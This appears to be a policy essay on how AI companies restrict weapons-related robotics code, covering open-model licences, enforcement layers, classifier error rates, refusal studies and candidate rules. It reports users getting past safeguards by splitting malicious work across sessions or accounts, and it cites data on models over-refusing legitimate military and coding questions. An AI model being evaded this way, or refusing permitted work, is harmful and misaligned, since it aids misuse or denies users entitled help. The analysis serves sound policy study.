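| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | MIT | None |
| ChatGLM-6B (Zhipu AI, 2023) | Zhipu's own | Bars military purposes |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI, 2025) | MIT | None |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | Modified MIT | None; very large businesses must display the model's name |

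Developers choose a licence for each release, so a newer model in the same family may have different terms. The trend is away from banning military use. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu all once had bans and have since released models without one. They probably wanted to make their models easier to adopt, not to attract arms makers. Company lawyers already know the standard licences, and switching to one means dropping any military clause.

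Llama has the most detailed terms. The policy for Llama 4, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, prohibits assisting activities that present "a risk of death or bodily harm", and lists military and warfare uses among them. The same clause covers activities subject to ITAR, so a company whose orchard-survey drones fall under the ITAR entry for swarming would arguably break the policy by using Llama, even if its business had nothing to do with weapons.

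Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* makes its usage policy binding by incorporating it into the licence. *Optime-30B*, by arpecious, reproduces the model card for Muse Glimmer, which puts illegal uses out of scope, including breaches of trade law, and refers developers to a usage policy. But Apache 2.0 doesn't make its permissions depend on a separate policy, so Muse Glimmer's policy looks more like advice. Meta's safety assessment in the card covers chemical and biological risks, hacking and loss of control, but doesn't mention conventional weapons.

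### Llama and two governments

The best-known test of Llama's ban came on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with close ties to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a chatbot intended to analyse military data and support operational decisions. The evidence came from the researchers' own papers. heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* describes the chatbot as seemingly not very powerful compared with commercial military software such as Palantir's. The Reuters report did not establish that soldiers had used it in operations.

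Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited this kind of work, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but the company could do nothing else. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Meta can't see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model returns. Meta would probably not have known about ChatBIT if the researchers hadn't published papers, and ending their licence would not have removed the model from their computers.

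Three days later, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies, and the private companies supporting them, could use Llama. Gizmodo presented this as a display of patriotism after the news from China. The timing suggests some connection, but Meta had already lined up partners such as Accenture, and such agreements usually take more than a few days to arrange.

Meta made exceptions for American military users but kept the general ban, which still appeared in the Llama 4 policy of 2025. Government agencies and others whose projects the policy prohibits can write to Meta, which decides case by case. This resembles Anthropic's separate contracts for governments. An unintended result was that American contractors had to ask for permission, while the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without it.

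Fortune (2024) noted that many open-source developers rejected Meta's description of Llama as open source, partly because of its restrictions on use. Meta addressed that complaint with Muse Glimmer, but gave up the military clause to do so. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Meta also plans to release the parameters of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time.

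None of these terms seem to have deterred Russia either. CSIS reports that Russian developers build government and military applications on Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. Only some of those models come with a military ban, and CSIS describes no difference in how readily Russian developers use them.

### Do strict rules only move people elsewhere?

If open models have few rules and nobody can enforce them, strict rules on hosted models may achieve little. A company that refuses to help a programmer loses a customer, and the programmer writes the weapon's software with an open model instead, where nobody else sees the rest of the conversation.

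This objection is strongest for common functions. Muse Glimmer runs offline on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to its model card, it solved 76 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test made from real software bugs. A model that good can surely write a tracker for a single object, and anyone who wants an autopilot can use ArduPilot without using a model at all. A hosted service that refuses such requests loses legitimate robotics customers and improves security very little, if at all.

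Switching to an open model gives noticeably worse results on some harder work, as Kimi K3's low scores in Anthropic's drone tests indicate, but the gap depends on the task. When Anthropic had models guess where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, the best Claude model had a median error of 20 kilometres, Kimi K3 26 and GLM 5.2 31, a difference that a person who switched would barely notice. With photographs, Kimi K3's median error was about ten times that of the best Claude model.

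How much users lose by switching to a weaker model also depends on their engineering skill. Anthropic found that the weaker models in the drone tests were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner could help fix with research and real flights. An experienced engineer could therefore get by with a weaker model, so strict rules on hosted models probably most slow groups like the cell in Yemen, which used Claude in place of software engineers.

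The cell's behaviour supports this to some extent. It kept returning to Claude even though Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests and free models were available. But Anthropic's cases don't include anyone who switched to an open-weight model after the first refusal, so we can't tell from them how common such switching is.

Some people who switch to an open-weight model are still supervised. The largest models need expensive servers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which Meta notes may set additional terms. A host can choose to read requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic can. Someone who runs a model on a laptop avoids this supervision but has to use a smaller, less capable model.

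The displacement argument also applies to civilian users. If a filter wrongly blocks a mine-clearance charity, the charity can switch to an open model. Mistaken refusals therefore do less harm than they would if hosted models were the only ones, although losing the better hosted model will set back a charity without programmers as much as it would the cell in Yemen.

Anthropic expects the gap between hosted and open-weight models to close eventually. It still argues that an imperfect classifier is better than doing nothing about the risk, and it wants more research on making open-weight models safe. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes restricting access to foreign open models and would rather have American ones outcompete them. Under either approach, developers could not recall a model that people have already downloaded.

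A company may also refuse weapons work because it doesn't want to take part, which is why Redmon stopped his research. That reason holds even if the work moves to other tools. But a company that blocks robotics requests for public safety needs some reason to think its refusals slow weapons developers down.

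## Can a company tell what a piece of code is for?

Refusals can slow weapons developers only if the company recognises their requests as weapons work. A company that hosts its model can check for this at several points, from when a request arrives to a review of the whole account months later. Each check uses different evidence, and requests for robotics code often lack the evidence needed to tell what the code is for.

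### The layers of enforcement

| Layer | Evidence available | Evidence usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | The current conversation and any files in it | The user's other sessions and real identity |
| Classifier | The request, the reply or both | The same |
| Account review | Stored conversations, account data, links between accounts | Anything the company didn't keep, and work done elsewhere |
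| Identity check | Documents, an employer, a description of the work | What the user later does with the code |
| Ban | The findings of a review | Whether a new account belongs to the same person |
| Appeal | The user's explanation and documents | Independent proof that the explanation is true |

Developers train models to refuse some requests. They can also use classifiers, which work from the same conversation but can be more thorough. In one Anthropic design, a filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first filter can raise more false alarms because its flags lead to another check instead of a refusal. Anthropic also found that classifiers recognise harmful outputs better when they process both sides of a conversation. This matters for code because a request to "fix the bug" may not show what the program is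 for, even if the corrected version contains a command to a detonator.

After a review, Anthropic may warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Its usage policy forbids spreading malicious work over several accounts or returning under a new account after a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include articles on appeals and exceptions to the policy. In an appeal, a user can supply evidence that wasn't available to any filter, such as a mine-clearance charity's contract.

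### What a split project hides

When a user splits a project across several sessions, the model and the classifiers lose the context that would explain each part. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who built phishing tools, but that the safeguards were less consistent once the user broke the work into smaller pieces. Weapons software is probably easier to hide this way than a fake login page, because so many of its pieces are ordinary robotics code.

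Reviewers can compare an account's sessions, but if the work is spread over several accounts, they first have to discover that the accounts are linked, as Anthropic did with the Russian drone team.

No single company can reconstruct a project that uses several providers. The developer of the Chinese air-defence software ran another model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic could not see what that model did. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information, and Anthropic says it told its industry counterparts when it found weapons developers working on other platforms.

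Some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their conversations. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can go back and reread it in light of later requests. In a biology case from the same report, a reseller used such an agreement to serve researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

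Whether a person reviews a safety flag can also depend on how customers reach the model. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for security professionals, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. No person there would correct a mistaken flag or follow up on a correct one.

### A buyer of magnetometers

The Russian procurement case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is the clearest example of the problem of ordinary-looking requests, though it involved almost no engineering. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. Claude helped them find suppliers, request quotes, compare prices and draft tender documents, some with about 40 items.

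The goods included German-made magnetometers, several thousand spacecraft-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The same user also won a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit. None of these is a weapon, and the user said the magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, were for a customer's biomedical work. A university might describe its order the same way. Anthropic called this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because the requests "seem individually mundane".

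The most revealing documents were briefings to the user's director, which Claude also helped to write. They described the purchases as a way round European trade controls and named the controls, but the emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. Someone who read an email without the briefings would probably have approved it, not knowing that it was misleading.

Even from the whole account, Anthropic could not determine what the goods were for. The user cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers for some orders, but Anthropic could not confirm any military connection for others. It had much better evidence that the user was evading export controls than that any particular magnetometer would end up in a weapon.

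Anthropic could ban the account without establishing the purpose of every order, because the user was in Russia, where it doesn't offer its services. It cited the same regional rule, along with the weapons ban, when it closed the account behind the torpedo project. The published cases therefore look easier than the general problem. A company that finds a user in Ohio writing guidance code has to judge the code and its purpose, since the user's location breaks no rule.

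### Classifiers without published error rates

Anthropic expects its new weapons classifiers, which also cover high-yield explosives, to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use. Neither of the September reports describing them gives an error rate, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one elsewhere. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons requests the classifiers miss or how many harmless robotics requests they block.

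Anthropic has published figures for a different classifier, which detects questions about nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test on synthetic conversations, it detected 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. If these figures all describe the same test, the missed 5.2 percent of weapons queries account for the 3.8 percent of labels that were wrong, so nearly three quarters of the conversations concerned weapons. In real use almost none would, so even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

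Nuclear weapons also have a more distinctive vocabulary than weapons software. Few hobbyists ask about enriching uranium, but thousands ask how to keep a camera on a moving object. The biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are a closer comparison, because vaccine research and weapons research can use the same methods.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier had a wide "safety margin", meaning it also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent. The figure shows how much a company can improve a filter within weeks, but not what share of the remaining blocks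 are mistakes.

A similar margin around weapons would cover autopilots, parcel-release latches and most tracking code. It would greatly hinder civilian robotics, and that would be harder to justify than in biology, where Anthropic fears a catastrophe.

When Anthropic blocks a biology request, it softens the effect by passing the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The same fallback would do little against weapons software, because Opus 5 got the best overall results in Anthropic's drone tests. Falling back to Sonnet 5, which almost never hit the simulated vehicle, would hinder someone building an attack drone more. It would also give a mine-clearance charity worse code, but that is better than a refusal.

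### Why most alarms would be false

Weapons requests are probably rare among robotics requests, so even an accurate filter would be wrong about most of the requests it flags. As an invented example, suppose a company receives 1,000,000 robotics requests, of which 100 serve weapons. If its filter catches 95 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will flag 95 weapons requests and 9,999 others.

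weapons requests flagged = 0.95 × 100 = 95

innocent requests flagged = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If each request came from a different person and the company closed every flagged account, it would ban about 105 innocent people for each weapons developer. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 10,500. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a wrongful-refusal rate of about 0.5 percent for an earlier set of Anthropic classifiers. At that rate, fewer than 2 percent of the flags in this example would be correct.

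The company can get better results by having staff review everything the filter flags. Suppose they recognise 90 percent of the weapons requests and wrongly confirm 1 percent of the innocent ones, and their mistakes are independent of the filter's.

weapons requests confirmed = 0.90 × 95 = 85.5

innocent requests confirmed = 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100

share of confirmed flags that are correct = 85.5 / 185.5 ≈ 46%

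That is a great improvement, but more than half of the confirmed flags are still wrong, and the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 weapons requests. At five minutes per flag, the review would also take staff about 840 hours.

The 46 percent figure holds only if the staff's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, which is doubtful if the staff read the same conversation that the filter processed. Words such as "target", "intercept" and "payload" are common in ordinary robotics and may mislead both. Suppose the staff wrongly confirm 30 percent of the innocent requests that the filter has flagged. About 3,000 innocent requests would then remain alongside the 85 or so real weapons requests, and fewer than 3 percent of the confirmed flags would be correct. If the staff repeated all the filter's false alarms, the review would not make the flags any more reliable.

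A company could easily overlook this problem. If it tested its staff on a random sample of all robotics requests, they might wrongly flag only 1 percent and appear to meet the assumption. The company would have to test them on innocent requests that the filter had already flagged. The staff and the filter also miss some of the same weapons requests, because a bare request for a tracker gives the staff no more information than it gives the filter.

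Reviewers are more likely to judge independently if they have different evidence, such as the user's other sessions or confirmed employer. Anthropic's two-stage classifier probably gains less from its extra stage than the simple calculation suggests, because both stages process the same exchange.

The company could also apply the filter only to requests that involve a release mechanism or a military target. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests do, and 50 of those serve weapons. The same filter would flag 47 or 48 of the 50 and only 9 or 10 innocent requests, so about 83 percent of its flags would be correct. But it would not examine the other 50 weapons requests, which might include all the trackers and autopilots.

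Even a 1 percent error rate gives an engineer who sends 200 requests during a project about an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if each request carries the same independent risk.

### What tests of refusals have found

Researchers have measured how often models refuse military questions, harmless coding tasks and biology requests. No published test appears to measure this for robotics or vision code, so results from those other areas have to serve as a guide.

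*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest refusal rates. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to flag as unsafe. The researchers gave the questions to 31 public models, searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and had another model sort the suspected refusals.

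| Model | Answered | Refused | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 2.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% |

The remaining answers were evasive or said the model lacked the necessary knowledge. FitzGerald and colleagues think the empty replies came from filters outside the model. If so, a test that counts only refusals written by the model would underestimate how often Claude 4.5 Sonnet's users got no answer.

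Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus refused equally often, although xAI's public rules on weapons are much looser than Anthropic's. A usage policy is therefore a poor guide to what a model will refuse. Newer models have since replaced these two and may behave differently.

The veterans chose questions that were likely to cause refusals, so the results don't show that models refuse most military questions. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits from evidence that civilian ones are unsuitable. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military test, scored models on how accurately they answered its questions and found few refusals. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent of those questions, compared with 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions, so the choice of questions can change a refusal rate about twentyfold. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious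 matters, such as when soldiers may open fire.

Ordinary programming causes hardly any refusals. *SkillShield* (2026), a study of security rules for coding agents, gave six models 731 harmless software tasks. With five existing defences in place, no model refused any task on safety grounds. The study's own rules caused a few refusals, and their wording made a large difference. Rules written in advance mostly named specific dangerous commands, and models following them refused between 0.11 and 0.14 percent of the tasks on average. Rules derived from earlier failures relied on broader warning signs, which harmless tasks sometimes shared. In the worst case, one model refused 16.3 percent of the tasks under these broader rules, compared with 0.27 percent under the more specific ones.

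For weapons, this suggests that a filter looking for detonation commands would interfere with far fewer roboticists than one looking for signs of pursuit or interception. The detonation filter would also miss more weapons work, which a test on harmless tasks cannot measure. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biology, addresses this problem by adding requests that a model ought to refuse because they involve high-risk organisms and give no medical or defensive reason. Without such requests, a model that refuses almost nothing would look better than a careful one.

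Someone could build a similar test for robotics with fairly little work. For *PurpCode* (2025), a project on safer code generation, six graduate students spent a combined 24 hours choosing 589 harmless coding requests from more than 3,000 candidates. A robotics version would need requests for trackers, autopilots and parcel drones, along with weapons requests that use the same vocabulary.

Most published complaints come from security researchers. They told PiunikaWeb (2026) that once Claude objected to something in a conversation, it could reject even simple follow-up messages, and they had to restart the session. One called this "absolutely obnoxious". Another, Tim Becker, argued that real attackers use models they host themselves. Complaints from robotics engineers are harder to find, perhaps because filters seldom block their work or because the weapons classifiers are still new.

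### Asking who the user is

Wybitul argues that the harm in a dual-use request depends on who is asking and why, so better filters cannot solve the problem. A company that infers this from the conversation relies on what the user chose to type. Wybitul proposes that companies sort sensitive outputs into categories and release each category only to users who have passed a suitable check. A basic identity check costs less than $2 per user, while riskier categories might require a professional certificate.

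Anthropic already does something similar for cybersecurity. Its verification programme has three levels (Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access), and approved users face fewer blocks. Applicants identify themselves, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security measures. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It normally requires the right to retain users' data, so the programme also preserves the history Anthropic needs to review an account.

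Some uses remain restricted even after verification. Under an earlier Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, users could not get access through a self-service application to activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* contrasts ransomware with "high-risk dual-use activities" such as looking for vulnerabilities, which verified professionals may be able to do. Approved users must still follow the usage policy, and Anthropic warns them that some permitted work may be blocked.

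A newer programme gives life scientists access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI offers a similar programme to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Verification is becoming more important to applicants because it can also determine who gets the best model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can currently use that model.

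An identity check would have exposed the user in the torpedo case, who falsely claimed to work in the American defence sector. It would have revealed less about the Russian drone team, whose ordinary freelance work might well have got them approved if they had lived in a country that Anthropic serves. Checking the procurement manager would have revealed little about the customers who wanted the magnetometers. Chipmakers have the same difficulty with the customers of their distributors.

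Verification is also harder to design for robotics than for security testing or virology. A security tester can show the system owner's permission, and a virologist may have a biosafety certificate. Someone writing a tracker has no comparable document, since a drone pilot's licence is evidence of safe flying but not of what the drone will carry. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. Trackers and autopilots are such parts, so a company that wanted to control every part of an attack drone would have to check nearly every roboticist.

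### Students, hobbyists and small firms

An identity check is a small burden compared with qualifying for a programme like Anthropic's. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest level, and need a paid plan to do so. A student with an assignment due on Friday can't wait seven business days. Many hobbyists have no employer or institution to vouch for them, and some would rather not link their identity to everything they ask a model.

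Small firms would have more trouble with the security requirements. By 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the passwords that let programs connect to a model. A large company has staff to make these changes, but at a three-person robotics start-up, the person who writes the flight software would probably have to make them.

Approval for cybersecurity covers an organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to use the model on a customer's behalf needs separate approval, and Anthropic has not begun reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. Similar limits would work poorly for robotics, because most robotics firms write software for machines they sell.

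Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass capabilities on or use them for other purposes. In robotics, that caution would affect some weapons suppliers, but also a company that sells unarmed mine-clearing robots to armies.

Wybitul points out that verification need not make anyone worse off if companies require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse. A roboticist who would have been refused then has a way to get approved. This holds only if companies don't start refusing more requests. Once a company can tell blocked users to apply for access, it may be more willing to block requests, and a student who could previously get code for a tracker without showing identification would then have to apply.

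## What would a usable rule say?

Classifiers, reviewers and verification staff can only apply the rule their company gives them. For weapons software, a usable rule has to meet five criteria. Users must be able to predict whether a project is allowed before they start it, and reviewers who see the same request must usually reach the same decision. The rule must stop a good share of weapons work without blocking ordinary robotics. The decision must also depend on facts observable in the code, the conversation or the customer's documents.

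A rule can easily meet four of the five criteria. A ban on all software that tracks moving objects would be predictable, consistent, effective and simple to check, but it would make the model useless to most roboticists.

A definition that suits a treaty may not suit a company. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) distinguishes definitions that try to capture how things really are from "engineering" definitions, which only have to be good enough for some purpose. Lundgren and Wood lean towards the engineering kind for weapons, and they warn against definitions that settle an argument in advance. Britain's defence ministry used to count a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let the ministry declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. An AI company could likewise define "weapon" so narrowly that none of its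 defence contracts involved one.

### How often do reviewers agree?

Research on other written rules suggests that reviewers will often disagree about a vague rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification for its models' behaviour. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles.

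People have the same trouble. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed in only 65 to 74 percent of cases on whether an AI agent had followed a policy. Their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. None of the automated evaluators scored higher than a program that labeled everything compliant would have. The study recommends turning each clause into a condition that someone can check against individual events, and marking the parts that still need interpretation.

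*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) traces unreliable results to policies that are silent, ambiguous or contradictory. These gaps made every model tested less consistent when it repeated the same task. A student who asks twice for the same tracker code might therefore be refused one time and not the other.

A company can measure this before it publishes a policy. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose giving a group of raters concrete cases and asking two questions about each: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? If p is the average strength of the verdict that the case is allowed, from 0 to 1, the disagreement score is

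disagreement = 4 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose ten reviewers consider an airport's drone-catcher, and six say the policy allows it while four say it doesn't. The score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1. If nine of the ten agreed, the score would be 0.36.

A policy that doesn't address a case also gets the worst score. When a rater answers that a policy neither permits nor prohibits a case, the verdict counts as one half. If all ten reviewers answered that way about a student's tracker, the score would be 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, even though they all agreed. A weapons ban without a safe harbour makes this result more likely. However, the score measures only ambiguity, so a rule that refused everything would get a perfect 0.

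Companies can also reduce ambiguity. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies borrowed from law: rewriting unclear rules, and telling a panel of judges how to interpret them. Both made the judges significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

Some vagueness is deliberate. Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that vague and changing policies let company leaders preserve "optionality". A better reason for vagueness is that nobody can list every future device. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) argues that in grey areas several decisions can be defensible under the same rule. Users can tolerate a grey area if the company has told them where it is.

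### Five candidate rules

A company could base its rule on a program's technical features, its stated purpose, its function, its connection to a weapon, or who uses it.

A feature rule might prohibit software that recognises military equipment, intercepts a fleeing vehicle or aircraft, or navigates through jamming. The advantage is that nobody has to guess at motives. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) would define AI weaponization partly by a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, which officials would measure with standard tests. They reject thresholds based on computing power because Ukraine's army already uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models.

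Gupta and Reddie would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets. That boundary is sensible for finished models, but it doesn't help with a tracker, which can follow a lorry or a tank without modification.

Under a purpose rule, an AI system would refuse a request if the user says, or the files show, that the software is for a weapon. Users know their own purpose, reviewers would need little engineering knowledge, and the rule wouldn't restrict roboticists whose work isn't for weapons.

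A function rule would prohibit software that chooses a target, or aims and fires at it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar test for deciding which military systems need extra oversight. To qualify, a system must depend on machine learning that brings AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. The machine learning must also contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human oversight.

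A usage policy should borrow only the condition about force. If Claude wrote a conventional guidance program for a missile, the program would contain no machine learning, so the test would not cover the missile even though an AI model had written its software.

If a rule covers advice, it covers systems such as Israel's Lavender, which reportedly listed targets for people to approve. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) argues that companies' red lines on fully autonomous weapons divert attention from such tools. It cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000.

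A function rule also protects research better than a feature rule, because a university group can publish a detector or a tracker without choosing a target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments unsure of AI's military importance will over-regulate it, for instance with publication blackouts and travel restrictions on researchers. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) had already called such restrictions "misguided" in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*.

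An integration rule would prohibit fitting or adapting any software to a weapon, whatever the software does. Like the export-control test of "specially designed", it focuses on the work done for the weapon. It covers guidance, which the function rule leaves out, as well as less obvious components. Shoker describes a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. In February 2026, OpenAI said that this use would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker thinks compliance depends on whether a tool that turns speech into digital commands helps to build a weapon or can be judged separately from one. An integration rule would prohibit fitting the tool to the drones, but a function rule arguably would not, because transcribing an order does not involve choosing a target.

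A user rule would limit help to people who have verified their identity and don't work on weapons, unless the company has approved their project. OpenAI already requires approval for national security and law enforcement uses. A user rule is the only one of the five rules that can distinguish between two people who send identical requests, if the company checks them properly.

### Ten requests

Suppose the first nine requests below are truthful and come from the people named. In the tenth, an unknown user asks for a tracker that sends a firing signal when an object is in the centre of the picture, but doesn't say what the signal fires.

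| Request | Feature | Purpose | Function | Integration | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist's wildlife-camera tracker | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A hobbyist's drone that follows a cyclist | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Check first |
| A farm-machinery firm's crop-spray timing | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A lifeguard service's drone that drops a life ring | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
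| A logistics firm's collision avoidance for warehouse robots | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| An airport's drone-catcher with a net | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Unclear | Allow |
| A gardener's water jet that scares off pests | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Check first |
| A newsroom's recognition of armoured vehicles in war-damage photographs | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
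| A mining company's navigation without GPS | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| An unknown user's tracker connected to a firing signal | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Unclear | Check first |

The feature rule refuses three civilian projects and allows the one request that should worry a reviewer. It treats the mining company like a missile maker because navigation software that works underground may also work despite jamming. The purpose rule allows every request, including the one from the unknown user, who hasn't said what the software is for.

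The function rule blocks the firing signal, but it also blocks the net and the water jet because both choose something and fire at it. Limiting the rule to weapons would allow the water jet and perhaps the net. But the reviewer would then have to know whether the signal fires a weapon, and the request doesn't include that information. The reviewer would need the same information to apply the integration rule.

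These requests are a better test of whether a rule permits ordinary work than of whether it stops weapons development. Someone building an attack drone could send the cyclist request word for word, and four of the five rules would allow it.

The next table applies the wording of two current policies to the same requests. The entries are the author's interpretations, and neither company has ruled on these cases.

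| Request | Anthropic's wording | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife-camera tracker | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drone that follows a cyclist | Allowed if the cyclist consents | Allowed |
| Crop-spray timing | Allowed; independent safety limits if Claude runs a hazardous sprayer without human approval | Allowed |
| Life-ring drone | Probably allowed, but the swimmer has not consented to tracking | Allowed |
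| Warehouse collision avoidance | Allowed | Allowed; human review if the model automates high-stakes safety decisions |
| Airport drone-catcher | Unclear: no destruction intended, but it tracks someone's property without consent | Unclear: may "compromise" another's property; needs approval if it serves law enforcement |
| Water-jet deterrent | Unclear: a ban on "intimidation" of animals | Allowed |
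| Armoured vehicles in photographs | Allowed as journalism, if nobody uses it for targeting | Allowed |
| Navigation in a mine | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tracker with a firing signal | Refused if it fires a weapon, otherwise unclear | Refused if it fires a weapon, otherwise unclear |

Several of the difficulties come from outside the weapons rules. For example, Anthropic's section on violence bars facilitating "violence or intimidation" against animals, and scaring pigeons is literally intimidation. Anthropic surely doesn't mean to ban garden sprinklers that scare pigeons, but a cautious classifier might block a request for the code to run one.

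### The net, the newsroom and the firing signal

The rules differ on the drone-catcher because it does nearly everything an anti-aircraft weapon does except destroy its target. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a draft by a former Google DeepMind researcher, would require human control over each decision to use force on people, occupied vehicles, vital infrastructure or anything else whose destruction could endanger bystanders. This requirement would cover an empty hobby drone only if the drone might fall on someone. Lundgren and Wood raise a similar problem with a recent UN definition, which covers systems "capable of" engaging targets in a way that results in loss of life. Because falling debris can kill, that definition could include almost any air defence system.

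For the airport, it matters more that the net is meant to catch the drone intact and that the airport has authority over its own runway. A reviewer can ask about both. The answer would change if the airport later wanted to replace the net with an explosive charge.

The newsroom's detector could also be used in a weapon. Gupta and Reddie mention *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Both projects recognise military equipment, but the newsroom's program counts wrecks in old photographs, while a weapon's program would have to find a point to steer towards in a live picture. How a program uses its results is therefore better evidence of whether it is weapons software than the labels it uses.

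The best way to settle what a "fire" signal does is to ask the user, since it could trigger a camera flash, a sprinkler or a rifle. If the user says it triggers a flash, the model can write the code for that flash. If the user won't answer, the company has good reason to refuse, because an innocent photographer could easily have answered.

### Should a company refuse lawful defence work?

Any of these rules could turn away people doing lawful work, including national defence. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stresses the "existential importance of using AI to defend" democracies. Under OpenAI's principles for national security partners, difficult choices about force belong to governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* rejects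 "all lawful use" as a standard but concedes that it has surface appeal, because governments have legal duties to protect their citizens and exist to serve the public interest.

A public usage policy mostly covers strangers, and a company can't tell from a request for fire-control software whether the sender works for a ministry or an armed cell. A ministry can identify itself, sign written terms and accept oversight, so refusing by default delays lawful defence work without ruling it out. Reviewers would also find it hard to judge whether a use is lawful. Shoker points out that American officials have repeatedly exploited gaps in the law, and a company seldom sees the government's legal analysis. Under the framework for government contracts, the company would demand that analysis before accepting an "all lawful use" clause.

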